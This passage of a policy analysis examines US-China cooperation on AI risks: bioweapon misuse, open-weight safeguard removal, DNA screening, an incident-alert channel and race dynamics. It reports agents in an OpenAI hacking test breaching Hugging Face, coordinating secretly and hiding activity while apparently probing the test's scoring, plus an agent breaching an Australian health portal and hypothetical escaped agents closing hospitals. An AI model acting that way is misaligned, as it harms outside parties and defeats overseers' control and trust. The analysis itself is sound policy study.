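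Developers' own assessments are more worrying. In a collection of essays from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian notes that several companies releasing models in 2025 could not rule out that the models would substantially help novices develop biological weapons (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security*, in Chinese). The companies added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

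These findings are compatible with the trial because they concern different people. A trained group stuck on one difficult step may get more from a model than a beginner who struggles with every step. If so, the immediate danger comes from a few capable groups, and intelligence services have a better chance of watching those than of watching every amateur.

Terrorist use of AI is still modest. Sun Chenghao, writing in the same collection, describes it as scattered and experimental, and most of his examples are of propaganda, recruitment and planning. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, for instance, supporters of Islamic State Khorasan circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader said the group was responsible. The first premise is therefore mainly a forecast. It may still justify cooperation, since even a small chance of a pandemic means a large expected loss.

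### What China has acknowledged

Chinese authorities have described the danger in terms that an American official could accept. In September 2025 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The new version covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In a passage quoted by China Daily, TC260 warned that extremists or terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of such weapons, "undermining existing control regimes and heightening peace and security risks across all regions".

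Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an evaluation of 18 models in seven risk areas, including biological and chemical risks. It placed models in a green, yellow or red zone, where yellow is an early warning and red is unacceptable. The lab reported that no model had crossed into the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study. American developers are similarly unable to show that their models are safe.

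The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* updates only five areas, which do not include biological and chemical risks. This leaves American officials with less recent Chinese evidence on these risks, where cooperation looks most promising, though the omission does not necessarily mean the lab has lost interest in them.

Chinese scientists have also joined foreign colleagues in warning about these risks. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and others signed a statement calling on governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), an institute that Zhang founded. They predicted that non-state actors with limited skills might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Their agreement makes the two governments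 less likely to dispute the basic facts, though it does not bind either of them.

### Whose terrorists and whose criminals

The premise that an attack could strike either country is most convincing for a contagious disease, because a government cannot count on an outbreak staying in its rival's territory, whoever the attackers meant to kill. A chemical attack would do most of its damage in one place, so a government that considered itself an unlikely target would have less reason to pay for prevention. Ordinary crime gives even weaker grounds for cooperation, because a government may put little effort into stopping fraudsters who use AI to steal from foreigners, particularly if they leave its own citizens alone.

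The two governments may also disagree about which non-state actors are dangerous. In the Tsinghua collection, Li Qiang uses "non-state actors" in its broadest sense, to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorist groups. The threats he lists include attempts to split a country and to spread hatred. Washington would be unlikely to help Beijing act against a campaign group that Washington considered legitimate. An agreement that named particular acts, such as building a biological weapon, would avoid much of this dispute.

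The shared threat from terrorists and criminals can still worsen the rivalry between the US and China. Lu Chuanying warns in the collection that non-state actors could frame a government for an AI-assisted attack, because such attacks are hard to trace. He also expects governments to respond to such threats by developing AI faster and relaxing their limits on its use.

### Free-riding and weakest-link protection

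A government free-rides when it enjoys protection that others pay for. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that shared benefits tend to be underfunded because each member of a group benefits whether or not it contributes, and so is tempted to leave the cost to the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that full protection from AI-assisted terrorism is worth 4 to each country. Each government's safeguards cost it 3 and provide half of that protection to both countries. If both governments adopt safeguards, each comes out 1 ahead. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the incentive is mixed even though both governments fear the same attack.

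Not all protection adds up in this way. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a circular island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so that wall determines how safe everyone is. If AI safeguards work like this, each government gets the full benefit of 4 only if both pay. If one stops paying while the other continues, it saves 3 but loses 4, so neither gains by cheating. The incentive is now shared, and the game is a stag hunt. But a government that pays alone loses 3 and gets nothing, so paying is worthwhile only if it is at least 75 percent confident that the other will pay too.

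The protection that safeguards on AI models provide depends largely on the weakest ones, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose. If American companies refuse a request that a comparable Chinese model will answer, the refusal achieves little, and the same is true the other way round. One country's safeguards still have some value even when the other has none, because a careless criminal may give up after one refusal.

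The weakest safeguards may be in a country other than the US or China. Lu points out that non-state actors can operate from developing countries, which have fewer resources for tracing them. He proposes a remedy that borrows from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It combines minimum standards for reviewing open-source models with a fund to help countries. The fund matters because a poor country with little to fear from an attack may not pay for safeguards itself.

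The third premise, that neither country can protect itself alone, is also too strong. A government can reduce the damage from an attack by improving its own disease surveillance, vaccine production and policing, whatever its rival does. But these measures cannot stop someone abroad from starting an epidemic, so the two countries still have something to gain from preventing attacks together.

### The dispute over open-weight models

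*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains why misuse is harder to control with open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once the developer has released the weights, it cannot see who uses them, cut off a dangerous user or recall the model. Training the model on a few harmful examples can undo its safety training. Running and modifying the largest models still takes considerable computing power and expertise, but a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and post the altered copy for everyone else. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) likewise acknowledges that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

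A joint limit on releasing weights would hurt China more than the United States. Almost all of China's models are open, according to Brookings, and Chinese developers have used that openness to embed their models in technical infrastructure at home and abroad. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private. In July 2026, a day after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Brookings expects that Beijing would see American pressure for limits as a disguised attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

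If a limit burdens one country much more than the other, the two may no longer share an incentive to adopt it. Suppose a limit benefits each country by 4 if both adopt it, but the burden is 1 for the United States and 5 for China. The United States gains 3 and China loses 1, so China refuses, even if it fully trusts the United States. The limit would still be worthwhile overall, since the total benefit of 8 exceeds the total burden of 6. The United States could win China's agreement by offering something that is worth more than 1 to China and reduces its own gain by less than 3.

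The United States would struggle to find something to offer China in exchange for limits on open models. Access to the strongest American models would help Chinese institutions find and fix flaws in their software, but Brookings calls that idea too politically toxic for US-China talks. It also advises against offering advanced chips.

The United States may lose more than the example assumes. The AI Action Plan encourages American open models for their "geostrategic value", and defenders in both countries use open models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The Standard reports that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work.

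### Withholding weights above a tested danger level

A less burdensome limit would apply only to models that fail a test. Xiao proposes deciding which capabilities a developer may release, rather than whether a whole model should be open or closed. A developer could freely release a model with general reasoning or programming skills but would restrict one with a demonstrated ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar framework, with full release in a green zone, staged or restricted access in a yellow zone and no release in a red zone.

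Such a test means little unless the developer attacks its own model. Tse and colleagues recommend removing the safeguards, training the model for harmful tasks and measuring what a well-resourced attacker could get from it. The developer compares the result with what existing models and other tools already offer. This comparison avoids banning a model that adds nothing new, but once either country's developers have released a dangerous model, the other country's developers can argue that releasing an equally dangerous one adds little risk. A joint limit is therefore much easier to defend before the first such release than after it.

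The two governments would also have to agree on the danger level. Tse and colleagues tie it partly to how well a society can withstand harm, so a country with strong public health defences might accept a model that another would reject. But if a developer releases a model's weights in one country, users in the other can download them too. The more vulnerable country would therefore want a stricter limit, and the other would bear much of the burden.

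The Chinese company Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, showed mild restraint in releasing its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. It had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and the model approached the best American systems on hacking tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI gave vetted security partners access first and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said no Chinese laboratory had, as far as he knew, publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

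Z.AI lost little by waiting two weeks. But if a model failed a serious test, its developer would have to cancel the release and lose the customers and influence it might have brought. The developer would bear most of that loss, but researchers and small companies that rely on free models would lose too. Many of them are outside both countries and would not be represented at the talks.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may let China keep releasing weights while giving up only a narrow set of abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. But a limit would still be needed, because an attacker could supply the missing information when using the model, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training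 material produces which abilities.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Restraints can also apply to materials instead of models. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from an American model, a Chinese model or a textbook, so it does not require the two countries to settle their dispute over open weights.

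Some suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has common screening rules, and its members have included US and Chinese companies. The AI Action Plan calls for institutions that receive US federal research funding to buy only from suppliers with strong screening. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks on DNA sequences among the measures that would help a society withstand AI-enabled harm.

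Screening requires suppliers to buy software and employ specialists to review suspicious orders. Researchers face higher prices and occasional delays. Because both countries have biotechnology industries, screening should burden them more evenly than a limit on open weights would. The main temptation to free-ride is commercial, since a supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. A national rule removes that advantage among domestic suppliers, and similar rules in both countries would keep either country's industry from undercutting the other's.

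Compliance is also fairly easy to check. An authorised inspector could place a test order and see whether the supplier stops it, without entering a military site or examining anyone's AI model. The governments would still have to agree on what to screen for, and each might hesitate to share information that would reveal its biodefence research.

Screening has a weakest link as well, since an attacker might find a DNA supplier in a country without rules or make the DNA with a laboratory machine. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons or AI-assisted fraud. But a government that requires it makes a biological attack harder to prepare on its own territory, even if its rival does nothing. If that benefit alone exceeds the modest cost, each government should require screening whatever the other does, and the game is harmony. If it does not, a government may still adopt screening once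 it is confident that the other will too.

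## Loss of control over AI systems

A government can require DNA suppliers to screen orders without slowing its AI developers, but it cannot fully guard against loss of control without slowing them, because part of the danger comes from haste. A laboratory in a hurry has less time to find out what its system will do before deploying it. Both the US and Chinese governments have reasons to want their own laboratories to move quickly.

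The United States and China share this danger in one respect, because neither government gains from an accident at home and an accident in either country could spread to the other.

But a country that rushes may also build the more powerful system first, even though rushing makes an accident more likely. A government that slows down alone makes an accident at home less likely, but it may lose its lead and is still exposed to accidents in the rival's laboratories. As in the earlier worked example, whether racing still looks tempting depends on how large officials think the shared loss is.

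Calls for the two countries to "cooperate on loss of control" often merge two requests. One is to tell the rival when an AI system has escaped or done serious damage, which is somewhat embarrassing and perhaps reveals a few secrets. The other is to slow development, which may mean losing a lead. A government can reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, as the United States roughly did in 2026.

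### The 2026 incidents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. They also tried to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster.

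METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, they harmed an outside company without any hostility towards it, while pursuing a good result on their assigned task. This matters for relations between rivals because investigators who look for a political motive behind such an attack may wrongly infer one.

For several days, Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, knew more about it than OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

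Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. China would have more reason to suspect one if an American company's agent breached one of its government systems.

The Hugging Face breach only loosely fits the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days before the company realised, but OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. Neither incident shows that an AI system can resist a determined effort to shut it down, the extreme case Mitre described to the Senate. But both show that agents can cause trouble across a border without that ability.

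### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI. In July the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the consensus the leaders had reached, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026).

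Bessent made a more specific proposal when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested a system for the two sides to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of it. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and officials prepared the next round through the same trade channels. The link to trade talks gives the AI talks a regular schedule and senior sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

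Trump played down the talks in public. As he prepared to receive Xi at the White House on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Roytburg noted that Trump's public position differed from what his officials were doing (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

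The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts are nearly identical. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, which does not appear in the Chinese text.

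The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean AI in general. But if an official later read "SI incident" in the older sense of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not qualify, which could cause trouble. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted a larger gap: it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

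On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange goes beyond an alert system, because testing before release could prevent accidents. He also said that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

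Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new rules as one of the threats to the improvement in relations.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for always keeping AI under human control.

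The Americans claimed more the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

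Xi's call for human control is consistent with both claims, but the evidence for them is American officials' later statements. No written statement from the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

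### What a working channel needs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a company might not tell its government about an incident, and that government could not then warn the other. Even a strict reporting requirement covers only what a company has noticed. In July, OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until about a week after it ended.

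The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious harm, whether physical or economic. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers.

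An agent usually gains access to a system before it does damage there, so Triolo's threshold could produce a warning while there is still time to act. But it would also produce many more warnings, mostly about minor intrusions, and the rival would learn something about the sender's systems from each one. Under Chan's threshold, warnings would be rare, but one might arrive only after the hospital has closed. The governments could combine the two by having technical staff routinely exchange reports of unauthorised access and reserving talks between senior officials for serious harm.

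Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Her division helps officials decide what a message should contain, but they may have to send the first one before they know which kind of incident they face.

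Triolo also thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would sit at each end. Engineers can judge whether the other side's explanation of a breach is plausible, but they cannot promise that their armed forces will wait for the results of an investigation. The channel therefore needs engineers who can quickly reach someone able to make that promise.

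The Chinese agenda is similar to Triolo's list. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set it out in *What Will the US and China Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?* (in Chinese), drawing in part on people close to China's negotiators. It wanted the two sides to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what should happen when a government fails to report. The overlap suggests that disagreement about the basic design is not the main obstacle. A penalty for failing to report would be harder to arrange, because someone would have to find out what the government knew.

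Triolo said the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the country that receives it, because it can disconnect vulnerable systems, and 2 to the country that sends it, because its rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. If sending the warning gives away secrets worth 1, each government gains by sending a warning, whatever the other does, and the game is harmony. If the secrets are worth 3, each government loses 1 by sending a warning, although each would be 3 better off if both always sent warnings than if neither did. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and negotiators can make the channel more reliable by limiting what a warning has to reveal.

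However, a government could attack its rival and then report an escaped agent as a cover story, and a very brief warning that "this was an accident" would not rule that out. Details that help the victim find and stop the agent are more convincing, because a real attacker would be reluctant to supply them. But such details are also more likely to reveal how the sender's systems work.

### An escaped agent in a hospital

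An AI agent could escape while an American company is testing it and shut down the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. Surgeons would postpone operations and ambulances would have to go elsewhere. If Chinese investigators traced the intrusion to servers in the United States during a dispute over Taiwan, they might well suspect the American government.

The players in RAND's exercise had to wait a week for an explanation, but officials might not wait that long if patients were dying. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times. He wrote that if AI agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

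The channel works best if the company notices the escape within an hour. The company reports it to an American official, who tells a Chinese counterpart when the agent escaped, which servers it is using and how to recognise it. Chinese staff warn other hospitals while the company cuts the agent off. Beijing may still demand compensation and an apology, but it has evidence that the escape was an accident.

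If the company has noticed nothing, the first call to the US government comes from Beijing. An honest American official would have to answer "we don't know", which sounds evasive. The official can improve on that answer by promising that every major developer will check its systems and report by a fixed time, but only if the government has the legal power to compel them. Beijing is also more likely to believe the answer if the same staff have already exchanged accurate reports about smaller incidents.

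Suppose instead that the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model and shuts down a hospital in Ohio. The developer may be unable to see or stop the agent, and the person running it may be in a third country. Beijing could truthfully say it had no control over the agent, and Washington might not believe it. Reporting duties that apply only to developers would miss this case, so such duties should also cover companies that run agents or rent out computing power.

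In all these versions, the hospital has closed before anyone uses the channel. The channel can stop an accident from leading to retaliation against a government that never ordered an attack. Preventing the accident requires more careful testing and stronger containment, and developers in a race are reluctant to take the time for them.

### The case for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for taking that time in his 12 September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

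Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". This is a large part of the case for slowing AI development. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, people have less and less time to find a fault in one system before relying on it to build another. A few extra months of testing could be worth much more than in an ordinary technological race.

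His three steps also suit a mixed incentive, because a company can take the first step alone and lose little if its rivals refuse. Independent evaluators might later give a foreign government some reason to believe that American developers were holding back, but evaluation alone does not slow development. Companies that agree to slow down together may face legal problems under competition law, and a pause that preserves the current ranking would benefit the leading companies, including Amodei's.

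AI employees supported the cause in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their views deserve consideration because they see how their systems behave before the public does and might lose money if development slowed. They are less qualified to judge how Beijing would respond.

Others want to go further. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. A government that expects great benefits from AI would find a ban much harder to accept than a slower pace, because a ban would require both countries to give up superintelligence rather than wait longer for it.

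### Washington's and Beijing's replies

On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump rejected "putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to climate change and other things he called hoaxes, and said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also opposed sharing AI with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." At APEC he called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements".

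His position has a better argument than the charge of a hoax, which is hard to maintain after the summer's incidents. Slowing down would delay whatever good AI can do, and the United States would have no guarantee that China would slow down too. A lead may also improve safety, because American developers who are well ahead can stop to investigate an alarming result without being overtaken. Bessent added a defensive reason in November, when he told CNBC that the American lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

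A larger lead also makes it easier to slow down, though. If the United States were nine months ahead, for example, a three-month slowdown would still leave it six months ahead, provided China did not speed up. If it were only two months ahead, the same slowdown would put it behind. If Trump is right that the United States is leading "by a lot", it can slow down with less risk of falling behind, although he uses the claim to argue against a slowdown. His conclusion makes more sense if every extra month of lead is valuable in itself, or if he is less sure of the lead than he sounds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

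By 20 November Trump was more worried. He said of super intelligence (SI), "Problem is, it may be too super", and gave this as the reason for joint guardrails. But at the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails cover accidents and do not limit the pace of development.

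Beijing's objection to slowing is harder to document. Trump said in September that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, but he is not a neutral source on China's position. Xi's remarks at the two autumn summits concerned safety and human control, and are consistent with wanting better safeguards at the present speed.

China nevertheless has a good reason to refuse a joint slowdown, because one that began now would preserve an American lead. American chip controls already hold Chinese developers back, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which made any American request for restraint look like another way to keep China behind. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

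This argument is strongest if Chinese officials think the danger is small. If they think an American laboratory might lose control of its most advanced system, they would see an American slowdown as protecting China too, even if it left China in second place. Beijing would then have reason to accept an unequal arrangement, perhaps in return for relief from some chip controls. It would also want a way to check that American developers had slowed down.

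A narrower arrangement would require a developer to stop running a system only after it had caused a serious incident, and only until the developer understood why. This would set each country back much less than a general slowdown, and would mostly affect whichever side had the accident. But it would give a company a strong reason to hide an escape, since reporting it would mean shutting down its best model while competitors carried on. If the two governments tied this demanding requirement to the easier one of reporting incidents, they could end up with fewer warnings.

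## Decisive weapons and shifts in national power

A government has more reason to hide an escaped agent, or to refuse to slow down, if it believes that coming second would leave it at its rival's mercy. That belief is also the basis of the best argument that American and Chinese incentives conflict. It has four premises: the first state to reach AGI gains a large advantage, it quickly turns that advantage into military or economic power, the loser's nuclear weapons do not protect it, and the winner cannot credibly promise to leave the loser alone. If all four are true, each government has reason to race, to sabotage its rival's programme or even to attack before the rival finishes.

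In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He argued that a country can keep the military balance if it falls behind on hypersonic missiles or stealth, but not if it falls behind on superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest this is because any single superweapon would matter less than the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else. A rival might eventually copy or counter one weapon, but by then the leader would have a newer one.

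### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. Both would usually prefer some division of whatever they dispute to fighting. One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which an agreement would benefit both sides, but at least one will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. A coming shift in power creates this problem because the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep the agreement once it is stronger.

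Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute something worth 20 this year and 100 over the years that follow, and that one of them will have AGI next year. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 50 to each. If they wait, the country without AGI will have only a 10 percent chance of winning a later war, and its losses from fighting would cancel out its expected gain. The country with AGI can then demand the whole 100. Before then, it can give its rival at most this year's 20, which is less than the 50 the rival expects from war, so the rival attacks. It does so even though both governments may know that a peaceful division giving each country 60 would be better for both.

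The outcome depends on how much the winner can take. If the weaker country could count on keeping 40 of the later 100, perhaps because it had nuclear weapons, waiting would be worth up to 60 and attacking would no longer make sense.

Hendrycks and Khoja see the same difficulty in AI. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They are probably right about bare promises, but a state that expects to become stronger can also give something up while it is still weak, as with the 20 in the example. A government that expected to win could give its rival inspection rights or computing power in advance, which would be harder to take back than a promise.

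### How long a lead would last

Most estimates put the American lead at months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap seems smaller in some fields. For example, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 approached the best American systems on hacking tests in August. These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so they may miss the most capable systems that developers keep private.

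Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a lead of a few months could be enough for domination, because it could grow abruptly during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as people, a developer with a six-month head start would complete five years' worth of human research before its rival began.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that progress will be so sudden. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Someone still has to validate a scientific discovery or manufacture a new product, so even a large lead in intelligence may take years to increase a country's power. Neither view has much evidence behind it, because nobody has yet observed full recursive self-improvement. But a government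 that planned only for Mazarr's gradual path would be badly unprepared if progress turned out to be sudden.

The country that loses the race to AGI might also steal the technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and China could easily make the same plan. American developers might be unable to stop such a theft. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that leading companies are far from ready to keep out sophisticated state hackers. He expects the main limit on other states to be how much computing power they have to adapt and run the systems.

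### From AGI to national power

A state that keeps its AI lead still has to use it. In his CNAS report, Jacob Stokes lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and knock-on political effects.

Only some of these give the two governments opposed incentives. New military capabilities do, and so does influence over information if the governments are competing for the same audience. Economic growth can make one country richer without making the other poorer, although a richer rival can afford more weapons. The first state to reach AGI could end up weaker than before if it loses control of the technology. The political effects could strengthen or weaken a country, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on American society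 so that upheaval does not weaken the United States.

Fearon, in his own paper for the Perry World House and RAND collection, gives a military example of how slow the conversion could be. An AGI might have a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but the government would still need factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, with different parts of the organisation wanting different things. He thinks the most important military effect of AGI may therefore be on the efficiency of a country's defence industry, which depends heavily on how well the country is governed.

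Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that the winner's benefits would build up gradually, so a rival that handled the risks better could overtake it. Suppose AGI brings 10 units of benefit a year to any country that has it. The first country loses 4 of those units each year to accidents. The second gets AGI two years later but has better safeguards and loses only 2 a year. Its total benefit catches up eight years after the first country got AGI, then pulls ahead. But this assumes that the leader does nothing to hold its rival down during those eight years. A rival's ability to resist would depend largely on its nuclear weapons.

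### Why nuclear weapons still protect the loser

Fearon argues that a state's nuclear weapons would protect it against invasion and against coercion over its most vital interests, even if its rival had AGI. To escape retaliation, the rival would need either to destroy the state's nuclear forces in one attack or to build a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks both are unlikely. He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is dangerous to invade because of its nuclear weapons. A much larger American economy, with or without AGI, would not change that.

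A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at about the same time. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and AGI gives the attacker a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 percent for each submarine, the chance that at least one survives is nearly one in ten, and one may be enough to destroy several cities. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have little reason to trust an AI system's estimate of their chances.

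The defender can also respond, often without having AGI itself. It can build decoys, choose routes at random or disconnect weapon systems from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could hide a small nuclear device in the attacker's country or deliver one by sea.

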